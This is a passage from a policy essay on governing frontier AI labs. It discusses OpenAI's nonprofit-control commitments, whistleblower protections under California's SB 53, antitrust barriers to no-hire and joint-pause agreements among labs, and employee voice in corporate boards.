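| The nonprofit calls on the business's technology and employees free of charge | The business cannot supply people who have left |
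| California receives 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the business or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors | Staff cannot shorten the notice, but it does not cover reinstating a chief executive or replacing the nonprofit's own directors |

A halt is the most robust of these powers because it stays in force without anyone having to do any work. The 21-day notice period would also help if frightened directors tried to sign away the nonprofit's control. The 2023 crisis lasted only five days, so 21 days would give California time to object, and the two sides have agreed to take disputes to a court in San Francisco. But Altman's return would not have triggered the notice requirement. Delaware requires advance warning of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might include a new nonprofit board, but a warning would not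 have made the old directors stay. The conditions therefore do more to protect OpenAI's structure than to help the people who run it withstand pressure.

A year later, *OpenAI Report Card*, published by campaigners, judged that the company had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are not also on the business's board, and the second, Christiano, joined about six weeks before the deadline. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman was arguably one attempt to do so, but its failure on balance supports Weissman's argument.

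Attorneys general also face a retention problem, because a company can leave their state. OpenAI's first commitment to California was to keep its headquarters there. California Attorney General Rob Bonta listed it beside safety in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). An official who wants to keep thousands of jobs in the state has a reason to avoid confronting the company, though moving is much harder for a company than for a researcher.

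### Protection for people who report dangers

Officials can use their powers only if they know what is happening inside a lab. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*. They asked for an anonymous way to reach the company's board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to be free to go public if that failed.

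California granted part of this in September 2025, when the governor signed SB 53, state senator Scott Wiener's bill on the most capable AI models. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe the lab has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

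A lab may not punish these employees for reporting or use a contract to stop them. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with their directors at least quarterly. This gives a board a source of information besides the chief executive, and gives a worried researcher an alternative to resigning. The protections took effect in January 2026, but the attorney general does not have to publish summaries of employees' reports until 2027, so it is too early to judge how well the protections work.

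SB 53 has large gaps. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at Anthropic, so the law probably would not have protected him there, although California's older whistleblower laws cover any employee who reports illegal conduct. SB 53 probably would not have protected Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR either, because METR is not a public authority.

That gap matters more if governments rely on private evaluators. Two days before the dismissals, Greg Brockman signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called its commitments "morally binding". In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), Alex Turner and Amber Scorah argue that under a voluntary system a company shares only what it wants to. All three work with or support whistleblowers, and OpenAI rejects their view of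 the dismissals, but an evaluator learns less from employees who fear for their jobs.

Labs can reasonably object that broader protection would also protect people who leak valuable or dangerous information. Legislators could address much of this objection by protecting only conversations with approved evaluators who are bound to secrecy.

### Why labs cannot agree not to hire

Labs could undermine the second premise by agreeing not to hire one another's researchers, but such an agreement would almost certainly be illegal in the United States.

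In September 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to cold-call one another's employees. Skilled workers often learn their market value from such calls, so the agreements held down pay and mobility. The department argued that the agreements were unlawful in themselves because they were broader than any genuine joint project required. The companies settled at once and accepted a five-year ban on such agreements. Employees then sued, and the six companies and Lucasfilm eventually paid about $435 million.

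The authorities have since taken a harder line. In January 2025 guidelines, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that companies may face criminal charges for agreeing not to recruit or hire each other's workers, even if the agreement is informal.

The law leaves a little room for hiring restrictions that a legitimate partnership needs. OpenAI might, for instance, have asked Microsoft to promise, as part of their partnership, not to recruit its staff en masse. A court would probably have weighed such a narrow clause on its merits, and the clause would have removed the offer that made the 2023 threat so credible. But it would also have trapped employees who wanted to leave for good reasons. Under a general ban on hiring, Jan Leike could not have moved to Anthropic when he lost faith in OpenAI's safety work.

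### Pausing together

An agreement among labs to slow down would leave researchers free to move, but it too could be illegal. Felstead, a researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains why in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits and harms, a test called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, meaning without hearing any justification, and a promise to limit output is normally one of them. Formally, a joint pause is a promise by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

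The risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a lab pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other labs pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. Felstead compares several versions:

| Design | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because the labs have agreed to nothing | Rivals may carry on |
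| Each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who triggers pauses | Intermediate, because one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work | A court may treat the contracts as one agreement |
| The labs sign a joint agreement to pause | High, because it resembles a plain limit on output | Its enforcement terms are also evidence against the labs |

A good motive may not protect the labs from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside the market. But a lab's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what federal officials decide.

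In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Altman and Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's essay on pacing, as Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Public agreement with a rival's essay falls well short of a contract, and the plaintiffs may find a conspiracy hard to prove, but the suit will make lawyers more cautious.

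The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, with little success. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also sought a narrower exemption in the annual defence bill.

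The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could also protect the leading labs' prices and market positions. Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and one warned that industries have long passed off anticompetitive standards as safety measures. But many wanted guidance, such as a letter from the Justice Department telling companies whether it would challenge a specific plan.

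In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). New guidelines could make a carefully designed scheme less risky, but they would not bind a private plaintiff or a state.

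### Rules that follow the researcher

A law requiring every lab to stop at a defined level of danger would largely solve the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, and Amodei wants legislation on pacing too. Such a law would also weaken the second premise more than any contract would, because a researcher who resigned to escape a safety rule would find the same rule at the next lab.

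SB 53 is a modest version of such oversight. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than some researchers earn in a year. It does not specify when developers must stop, so a researcher can still move from a strict lab to a lax one.

A stricter law would have to deal with start-ups and foreign labs. SB 53's heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they would not cover a firm that departing researchers had just founded. This loophole is limited because a new firm cannot train a leading model without enormous computing power, and legislators can base the threshold on computing power instead. Foreign competitors are a more serious problem. An American law would not cover a Chinese lab, and it might give researchers who disliked the rules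 a reason to move abroad. Few would probably go, but the competitive-pressure argument would still apply if none did, as long as a foreign rival gained ground.

### A formal voice for staff

The remaining problem is that the retention argument gives influence only to employees whom rivals want to hire. A formal say in decisions would give an office manager the same standing as a star researcher, and employees could use it without threatening to leave.

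Germany has the best-known system of employee representation on boards. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers fill half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses top management, but the chair, whom shareholders can choose, can break ties. Britain's corporate governance code recommends that listed companies appoint a director from the workforce, set up a workforce advisory panel or make an existing outside director responsible for hearing employees' views. A company that chooses none of the three must explain what it does instead.

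Among AI labs, Anthropic comes closest by letting employees vote on one designated director. But that vote can only restrain the outside trust and gives employees no new way to challenge the founders.

A larger role for staff would have drawbacks too. Where employees own shares, board seats would give them a second way to advance their financial interests. They would also vote on risks that fall mostly on people outside the company. Consultation avoids much of this problem because directors must listen but may still disagree.

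A secret ballot might have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023. They could have asked employees separately whether they wanted Altman back, trusted the board and would accept an independent inquiry. Private votes would also have reduced the fear of retaliation and could not have prompted colleagues to follow, as visible signatures can. Employees could still have bluffed about leaving, and a board that lost such a vote by 90% would have found it even harder to stand firm.

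Dissenters also need a channel that works between crises. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior posts for safety staff to counter people's reluctance to deliver bad news. They also warn that organisations often end up following risk management procedures for their own sake, without reducing the risk. OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline since 2024, but the three researchers it dismissed in 2026 still felt they had to take their case to social media. It is easier to judge a channel by what happens after a complaint, such as how often managers change a plan and whether the person who complained still has a job a year later.
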